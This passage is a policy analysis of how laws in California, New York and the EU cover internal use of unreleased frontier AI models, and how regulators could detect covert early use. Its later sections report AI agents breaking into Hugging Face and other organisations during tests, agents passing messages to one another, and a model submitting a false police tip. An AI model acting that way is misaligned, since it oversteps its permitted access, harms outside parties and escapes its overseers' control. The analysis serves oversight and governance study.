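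Rules that apply only at release would add to this incentive. If a developer must complete tests and reports before selling a model, but not before using it for research, each new requirement makes keeping the model internal slightly more attractive. Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable systems may therefore remain where oversight is weakest. Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case. Stix and colleagues quote the company's plan to have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A rule triggered by release would not cover any model the company built before that product.

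The size of this effect is unknown. A developer that expects to earn billions from a model won't give up that revenue to avoid a few weeks of paperwork. Where the law doesn't cover internal use, keeping a model internal is lawful.

### Secrecy that breaks no rule

Developers have good reasons not to disclose internal models. Kwon and Casper accept that training and testing methods are legitimate trade secrets, and that companies may reasonably worry that a regulator would leak them or have to publish them under transparency laws. They also note that foreign states may try to steal internal models, which is a reason not to advertise them. Stix and colleagues add that a company may withhold information about its progress to avoid helping competitors or speeding up the race. Fear of a public reaction, the motive Patel raises, is less admirable but also lawful.

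These are reasons to keep information from competitors, thieves or the public, but they don't justify hiding a breach from the regulator, which can receive a report in confidence. In the 60-day case, the developer couldn't cite trade secrecy to leave the early research out of its report, because disclosing that staff used the model on day 3 reveals nothing about how the company trained it.

A developer's motives for secrecy can be mixed. Telling only a small group about a model protects the company's methods, and it also leaves fewer people who could notice a breach. So an outsider can't infer from tight secrecy alone that a developer has something to hide.

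### Breaches that nobody decided on

Some breaches would begin with a convenient label. Kwon and Casper observe that a company would class a model that speeds up work on its successor as "R&D", but that the model is in operation if judged by what it does. In the 60-day case, a team that has the new model repair the successor's code might call the work an evaluation, which the rule allows. Everyone involved may sincerely believe the label, but they have little reason to question it because it lets them carry on working.

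Managers may also be unaware of internal use. The person who signs a report to the regulator usually relies on what research teams tell them. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems in which software chooses an AI model for each task. Such software might start sending research jobs to a new model as soon as it became available, without anyone deciding to break the rule. The report would then be false, even though the person who signed it believed it.

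Good records would reduce this risk, but companies may neglect them. Stix and colleagues argue that developers have less incentive to invest in safety for internal use than for products, because safer products improve a developer's reputation and are more useful to customers. The same is probably true of tracking who uses an internal model and for what.

The pressures in the two-developer game also affect these cases. A manager whose team is ahead of schedule has little reason to ask which model the team is using. Avoiding the question is worse than an honest mistake but not quite a decision to deceive, and a regulator might struggle to tell which had occurred. Threatening larger penalties would do little about mistakes nobody has noticed. Clear definitions and a named person with a duty to check would probably help more.

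### Reasons to comply

Revenue is a large part of why developers release models, but on its own it gives them little reason to obey a rule about internal use. A developer could break the 60-day rule on day 3 and still start selling the model on day 61. Revenue would become a reason to comply if the regulator could delay the sale, which Kwon and Casper list among the possible penalties.

Reputation may matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and their rivals copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

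This is a first-hand account, but from someone with an interest in its being true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, misleading its rivals about what recruits want. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. More basically, recruits can reward only the practices they hear about, so a hidden breach doesn't hurt a company's reputation until someone reveals it.

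Anthropic has nevertheless changed its behaviour, though no law required it to. In September, Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. The 14-day wait followed in November, along with news of a delay in training, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A spokesperson had already told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

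The delays slow the company fairly little. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait on every model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a single six-week delay to the start of training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Häggström assumes six more generations of models before capability reaches a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days. These actions show that a developer will voluntarily make a small sacrifice, but not that it would make a large one or that reputation was the motive.

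Liability to investors is a newer deterrent. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public. US law lets investors sue over important false statements in it. A company that told investors it was obeying a waiting period while secretly breaking it could therefore face shareholder lawsuits as well as action by the regulator. But shareholders also want growth, and there is no clear case yet of this liability changing how a developer uses an internal model.

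Staff have been more visible. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. Two months later, Amodei used their phrase and linked to their statement. He said he changed his mind because of the faster pace of AI and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The staff may therefore have helped set the agenda without changing the decision. Some of those who spoke to Mills feared that executives would still choose profit over safety.

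Fear of losing the government's trust is harder to separate from other motives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and said it was publishing for transparency. It volunteered bad news about internal use, but the models had acted on other organisations' websites, where the owners might have found traces of what happened. If a developer used a model early for research on its own computers, no outside organisation would have such traces.

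## Which internal uses the law already covers

The 60-day rule is hypothetical. The main frontier-AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require plans, risk assessments and reports, but they set no waiting period and don't require a developer to get a regulator's permission before its staff use a new model. A developer that started using its model for research on day 3 would therefore probably be acting lawfully today. It would be deploying the model covertly only if it hid something that one of these laws required it to report.

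### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties about internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

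Both thresholds leave gaps. The hypothetical model in the earlier calculation of copies took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, so the law would not cover it unless later training added more than 4 × 10²⁵. A company that sells nothing could train the most powerful model in the world and have none of the internal-use duties, though it would still have to report serious incidents. In the 60-day case, the developer and its model are both assumed to exceed the thresholds.

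SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report that must accompany each new model is due only at release. Before then, the developer's main obligation is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Three of the ten subjects in the framework directly concern internal models. The developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight; how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally"; and how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

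"Catastrophic risk" here means only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover a company quietly using an internal model to pull far ahead of its rivals, although this danger is one of the main reasons people give for regulating internal deployment.

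SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out. A developer can promise very little, but it must do what it promises. If a developer wrote a waiting period into its framework, such as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, breaking it would violate California law. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a binding wait. The developer could still shorten the wait by amending the framework, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

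The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report this even if nobody was hurt and the model had never been released outside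 the company.

In the 60-day case, the regulator would not reliably learn about the work on day 3 from any of this. Using a model to write code is not an incident. If the developer had sent its last quarterly summary just before training ended, the next would be due around day 90, a month after the waiting period would have expired. Even then, the law requires a summary of risk assessments, not the date staff began using the model.

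The developer could still break the law in two ways. It might skip a review its own framework required before extensive internal use, though it is unclear how much use is "extensive". One engineer sending the model one bug on day 3 surely isn't, but a whole team sending it every bug by day 20 probably is. The developer might also make a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. The statute excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. This would protect the manager who signs a report without knowing that software has been sending jobs to the new model, but only if it was reasonable to rely on the research teams.

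### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses much of the same wording as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any developer. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, the same three subjects about internal models in the developer's framework, and the same undefined word "extensively". The main differences are below.

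| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
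| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

Under the registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statute does not require the office to approve the statement before the developer starts work. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but it need not mention its models. A developer could therefore train and use several generations of models under one statement without telling the office that any of them existed.

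The office, however, prescribes the form and contents of the disclosure statement, and it may consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make developers report the date they begin using each new model internally, without new legislation. It would find it much harder to use a power over reporting to impose a waiting period.

If the 60-day case happened in New York in 2027, the result would be much the same as in California. The regulator would know the developer's name and whom to contact, and could refuse a slow reporting schedule, but it still would not routinely learn about day 3. The law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a developer that did all its work in another state might have no obligations to the regulator for that model.

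### The case for EU coverage

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Whether it applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use depends on how its definitions, which come from product-safety law, are read. Pistillo works through the arguments on both sides and regards the question as open.

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which combines a model with other components, such as the software and tools that let the model act. The Act covers an AI system once a developer places it on the market or "puts it into service". It covers a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, only once the developer places it on the market. This matters because the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the part of the Act aimed at frontier models, falls on developers of general-purpose models.

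The best argument for including internal models connects the two categories:

1. Under Article 3(11), a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union".
2. Staff who use a frontier model for research normally use it within a system, because it needs access to code, tools and computers.
3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, provides that when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
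4. Therefore, a developer that gives its staff in the Union a new general-purpose model as a coding agent has placed the model on the market, and owes the duties that come with it.

Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include any business use, which would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service". Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would distort enforcement, because the Act would apply to an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the company's strongest model.

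### The case against

Recital 97 also contains the most serious objection, because it exempts a developer's own model from the duties when the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not "essential" to any product or service it offers others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote. It deserves more attention because the third step above relies on the same recital, and it is hard to hold a developer to one sentence of the recital while denying it the benefit of another.

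Much therefore depends on whether AI research is essential to providing a product. A developer could argue that it isn't, because the successor is not yet a product and staff could have built it with the old model, which in the earlier example would have taken only nine and a half days longer. A regulator could answer that a frontier developer's products are its successive models, and that a model doing much of the work on the next one is part of how the company supplies them. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, so calling that work inessential seems strained. The regulator has the better argument against a company that sells models, but its argument is weaker if the company intends to sell nothing for years. The developer with the least outside scrutiny may therefore also have the best claim to the exemption.

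The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly resolve this. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include internal uses that are essential to what the company supplies to others or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is therefore hard to argue that a model must be sold before the Act can apply. The example still depends on what counts as "essential", though, and does not mention AI research.

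The Act's research exemptions exclude fewer internal uses than they first appear to. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that the developer also means to sell has more than one purpose. Recital 25 keeps other AI systems used for research subject to the Act, and treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research.

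A model trained only to do AI research, and never meant for customers, is a harder case. Pistillo separates scientific research from product development by analogy with REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, work done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year counts as scientific research, while scaling up a production process counts as product-oriented. A small model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw, to study how the flaw behaves, would therefore count as scientific research, while a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient would count as product development.

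Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Very large projects can still be science, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A developer might also use its internal model to discover a general principle of learning, publish it, and then build the next product on it. Purpose alone would not clearly classify that work as either scientific research or product development.

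Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads the exemption as covering work that people do on a model, but not work that the model does for them. This is close to the earlier distinction between testing and real work. On this reading, attacking the new model on day 3 to find its weaknesses would be exempt, but having it write the successor's code would not.

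A developer has a stronger argument under Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that helps to build its successor fits those words fairly well. The regulator would reply that, under Recital 97, the model was already on the market once staff began using it in a system, so the exception no longer applied. That reply relies heavily on a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice allows recitals to clarify an article but not to override it.

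Coverage may also depend on where the model is used, because Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union". The argument above applies if a developer's staff in Paris use the new model, but its first step fails if only staff in San Francisco do. Article 2(1)(c) separately covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, which could include research results shared with a European office. But that provision covers systems, and it is not clear that a system used abroad has been put into service in the way that would make its model count as on the market. Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how the authorities will interpret "in the Union".

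The Act probably covers a frontier model that a commercial developer's staff in Europe use to build products. If the developer uses the model only outside Europe, the Act probably does not cover it until the developer offers it in Europe. A court could disagree on either point.

The Commission can now enforce the law, whichever internal uses it covers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

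The question also became more practical over the summer. OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face found that a research model available only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role". In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) used the incident to argue that companies can't assume their internal models fall outside the Act, but claimed only that such models "may" be covered.

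### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The Code cannot extend the Act to more models, but it addresses internal use much more explicitly than the Act does. It defines "use" to include use by the developer, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that developers must assess.

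Measure 4.2 of the Code resembles a requirement for permission. A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But the developer makes this determination itself, using risk tiers and criteria that it defines. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could describe its own offices as a lower-risk setting that needs weaker safeguards. In the 60-day case, the developer could approve its own use on day 1 or day 3.

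The regulator would learn more from the Code's reporting rules. When a signatory places a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model's past and expected uses, including any use in developing other models. The report must also outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Kwon and Casper observe that for models that never reach the market, the Office mainly gets the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

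The argument about scope therefore affects when the Model Report is due. If Pistillo's reading is right and some of the developer's staff are in Europe, the model counts as placed on the market on day 3, and the report is due then. If the reading is wrong, the report is due when the model goes on sale in Europe, perhaps on day 61. In both cases an honest report would have to disclose that the model had been working on its successor. The regulator might learn of this two months late, but a signatory that wanted to hide the early research would have to omit it from a report that is specifically required to cover it. Neither American statute requires developers to address the subject so directly.

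### Changing models and regulators who don't know what to ask

Kwon and Casper examined these laws and a proposed federal law in January 2026 and found three gaps. First, the laws' scope is unclear, as the disputes over "extensively" and "own use" show. Second, the laws rely on fixed checks even though internal models keep changing. Third, regulators often need information to establish their authority to demand information.

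The problem with fixed checks is worst in the American laws, under which a developer reviews its framework once a year and sends summaries every quarter, while its staff may retrain a model or give it new tools every day. Both states let the developer decide when it has modified a model enough to require a new public disclosure. The Code of Practice is better designed, since it calls for a new evaluation when training compute, inference compute or the model's access to tools changes. But a signatory must update its Model Report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined", and the signatory decides whether it has. A long series of small changes might never seem to require an update.

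Kwon and Casper use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as an example of the information problem. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and those that did not comply could not deploy their systems.

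On paper, these powers are stronger than any state's. The bill's definition of a developer arguably includes a company that uses its model only for internal research. But the bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that stays inside. The department could also demand materials only from companies the law covers, and it might not know which those are, because coverage depends on facts that only the company may know, such as how much computing power it used. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and that the department might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

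This is too pessimistic about the best-known companies. So few can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations that an official could easily write to all of them. The circle is much harder to escape for individual models. In the 60-day case, the developer is well known, but nobody outside it knows that it has just finished training a model. The department could demand the new model's weights only if it already knew, or guessed, that the model existed. New York's register lists companies but not models, so it solves only the easier half of this problem. Requiring developers to declare each new frontier model when training ends would solve the other half, at least for those that comply.

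Regulators of other dangerous technologies step in before there is a product. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit their clinical trial plans before testing on people.

### What could trigger a duty instead

Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could depend on how a model is used, whatever the company calls the activity. The duties might begin when the organisation relies on the model's work, when the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. Under such a rule, a team that labels its coding work an evaluation would still have these duties from day 3. However, a regulator would usually have to rely on the developer's account of what the model was doing.

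They also consider a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computing power a developer has used to run a model. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument, and it would restrict how heavily a company could use a model before its safeguards had to meet the rules. But it may not track risk well, as the earlier example shows.

Suppose duties began once a developer had used 1% as much computing power to run a model as to train it. Training occupied the whole cluster for 90 days, so 1% is 0.9 days of the cluster's time. If the developer used 12% of the cluster to run copies of the model, it would reach the threshold in seven and a half days, or in about 37 days if inference were one-fifth as efficient as training. A team running only 100 copies would take more than nine years to reach it, even though 100 copies working around the clock could contribute a lot to the successor in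 60 days. A lower threshold would cover that team, but also a company that had only tested its model thoroughly.

Company size, measured by revenue, is the easiest trigger to check because large companies already calculate their revenue. California and New York both use it to decide which companies have the internal-use duties. But revenue doesn't show when a particular use begins, and it is a poor measure of danger for a well-funded company that has nothing to sell.

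These triggers would work better together than alone. Training compute or research spending could determine which companies must declare their models, without exempting those that have no sales. Each duty could then begin when the model first does real work, or when its inference passes a set limit if the developer claims it is still only being tested. This would be more complicated than the present rules, and developers would need better internal records to comply.

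From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it isn't required to review the word "extensively". It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies.

### What a useful report would contain

The American statutes largely let developers decide what to include in internal-use summaries, and two guides from 2026 suggest what the summaries should contain. In one, Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, designed a single report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The report considers the means, motive and opportunity for two threats: a model misbehaving on its own initiative, and an employee misusing or stealing a model.

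For a misbehaving model, evidence about means includes its scores on research and software tasks and how much it contributes to real research. Evidence about motive includes past misconduct and "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparent chance to do something forbidden. Evidence about opportunity includes the model's permissions and how the company monitors it. For employees, the report would cover how much more harm someone could do with the internal model than with a public one, how the company vets staff, and how many people have each level of access. Maheshwari and colleagues would put the section on employees in a confidential annex, because publishing details of the defences could help a thief.

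Charnock and colleagues group their proposals into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Three of the disclosures they propose would be particularly informative about research: the share of a developer's internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month; whether those models typically run for seconds, hours or days without human direction; and the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. A regulator could use the last figure to tell whether people still control how the company builds its next model, which it could not learn from a benchmark score.

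Developers have reasonable objections to answering all this in public. The share of computing power going to internal work could reveal a company's strategy, and a sudden rise might push rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues propose sending the details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publishing only summaries. Some information, such as which family a model belongs to, could go to regulators first and become public after a short delay. They concede that this can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads, but argue that developers benefit from finding bad practices early. That is true of honest mistakes, but it would not persuade a developer that was deliberately breaking a rule.

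The timing of reports matters as much as their content. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that the developer write a new risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. If the law also required the developer to file that report immediately, the regulator in the 60-day case would hear about the new model around day 3, while it could still act.

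To enforce a waiting period, a regulator would also need dates that are missing from the disclosures Charnock and colleagues list. The report should state when training ended, when staff first used the model or any earlier checkpoint for something other than testing, and what that work was. These details would not expose a trade secret, and they would commit a named person at the company to specific claims that would be harder to excuse as misunderstandings if false.

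Such a report would still be the developer's own account. Kwon and Casper propose that regulators receive the evaluation data and methods behind each summary, which would help them check claims about what a model can do. But test results can't show what staff were doing with the model on day 3, so a regulator that doubted the dates would need other evidence.

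## What can be seen from outside the company

A regulator that doubts a developer's report can look for evidence from other sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre and accounting for the work done in known data centres. Outside evidence is fairly good for the first task and poor for the second. The 60-day case falls under the second, because the developer would run its new model on computers the regulator already knows it has.

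### Finding a hidden data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI estimates how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling units. Where another figure was available, such as one based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It also reads the air-quality permits that companies normally need for diesel generators, and sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones to tell whether a site has started operating.

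The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a regulator could know about one many months before it runs any model. Permits may reveal a site even earlier, but companies change their plans, and some local governments don't put permits online.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably identify sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure rests on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a deliberately hidden site could escape notice even if it were considerably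 larger.

Electricity supply is a second clue. Large sites need transmission lines that are visible from space, which is one reason *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes satellite surveillance among its methods. A government could also search utility records for customers whose power use is high and steady. However, cryptocurrency mines fit this pattern too, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think energy readings can be converted into a rough estimate of computing, though perhaps one that would catch only large violations.

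Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, because so few companies make the chips. TSMC alone manufactures almost all advanced chips, and three companies make the specialised memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain no more than about a million chips, which would still be very large.

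Sales records could also give some warning, since Epoch AI assumes that about three months pass between a chip's sale and its first use. But these records name the buyer without showing where the chip is. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding customs data and reports of unusual payments, which governments already use to track arms exports and money laundering.

Most of these authors are writing about governments, and a secret site makes more sense for a government than for a company. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, even a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million, and builders, suppliers and lenders would all know something about it. A developer that only wanted to use its new model 57 days early would have little reason to build one.

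### Finding a forbidden use in a known data centre

On day 3 of the 60-day case, staff start sending their work to the new model instead of the old one. The building, cooling units, power lines and number of chips are the same as on day 2, and no permit or sales record changes.

Measuring the site's electricity more closely would probably not help. In the earlier example, the developer's cluster could run about 77,000 copies of the model, so a team using 100 copies would need only 0.13% of it. Epoch AI's estimates of a whole site's power can be off by more than a hundred times that. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to work out what chips are doing from readings such as power consumption if the operator is trying to mislead. They were concerned with spotting large training runs, and it would be harder still to tell one model from another when both are writing code.

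Outsiders often can't tell who is using a data centre. Developers rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for any particular site is often secret. Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Satellite images can provide context. A regulator that sees a developer's new cluster start operating might reasonably guess that a larger training run will follow, but not when it will end. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images alongside other methods, but Baker and colleagues class them as a less robust supplement to methods that rely on the chips, on devices attached to them, or on personnel.

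### What developers publish

Sometimes a developer reveals an internal model by publishing its work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

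From that day, anyone could tell that OpenAI had a powerful model it wasn't selling. This narrows the regulator's information gap, because an official can ask about a model once its existence is known. But the manuscripts don't show when training ended, or whether staff were also using the model to build its successor. Writing mathematics for publication counts as real work under the test used earlier, but it isn't AI research. If the hypothetical 60-day rule had applied to OpenAI, the manuscripts might have proved early use but not a breach.

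In a more recent case, the US government heard before the public did. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on 5 December, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. But the government learned about the findings because the companies chose to tell it. A developer hiding a breach could say nothing, so silence is poor evidence that a developer is obeying the rule.

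A developer can't hide its release dates, and a run of unusually quick releases might suggest that it is using each new model early. But the effect is small. In the earlier calculation, breaking the rule cut the time needed to build the next model from 160 days to 150.5, about 6%. A chip shortage or a rival's release could easily shift a launch by more than that. The gap grows to about 48 days over five generations, but a regulator that waited for it to grow that large would detect the violation several models too late.

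Financial filings, which usually appear weeks after the end of a quarter, can show that a company is spending much more on computing, but not which model its researchers used on a given day.

Employees can name a model and describe what it was doing, but their remarks are often vague about dates. OpenAI, for example, did not mention its staff's use of GPT-4 until the model's launch, and it gave no starting date.

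### What accidents reveal

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the intrusion to 10 July. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

Hugging Face detected the break-in without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used. It suggested that they had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Most of the activity actually came from a research model available only inside OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it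 to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

The public therefore learned who was responsible 11 days after the intrusion began. That is quick, but it depended on OpenAI's own investigation. The victim had excellent evidence of the attack but didn't know that the model existed.

The delay is longer if counted from the first signs. Agents in OpenAI's training runs left a message for one another on 12 May, 70 days before the disclosure, and reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 56 days before it. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account, *Brief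 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on what they had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests, and it found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Anthropic said on 30 July that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected. One of the models was an internal research model, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months, which members of Congress complained about in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar.

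A less serious incident took almost as long to emerge. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its own account two days later. Anthropic took 81 days to detect and report the tip, though the police complained of a two-month delay.

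| Event | Date in 2026 | Developer's role made public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents begin breaking into Hugging Face | 10 July | 21 July | 11 days |
| Claude submits the false tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
| Claude first breaks into an outside organisation | April | 30 July | At least 91 days |

If the regulator in the 60-day case learned of the breach after 11 days, on day 14, an order to stop could still prevent most of the forbidden research. If learning of it took as long as Anthropic took to notify the Philadelphia police, the regulator would find out on day 84, more than three weeks after the waiting period ended. The real average delay is probably longer than the table suggests, because the table can't include incidents that never came to light.

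None of these incidents was covert deployment. The break-ins happened during testing, which the 60-day rule would allow, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. The incidents also affected other people's systems, whereas early research on a developer's own computers need not.

Outsiders occasionally learn of a problem before the developer does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April a tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms were using its models for unassigned work. They had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic closed it off within 90 minutes of finding out. It could act that fast because the tip concerned a specific misuse. A general impression that a company is moving suspiciously quickly is far less useful.

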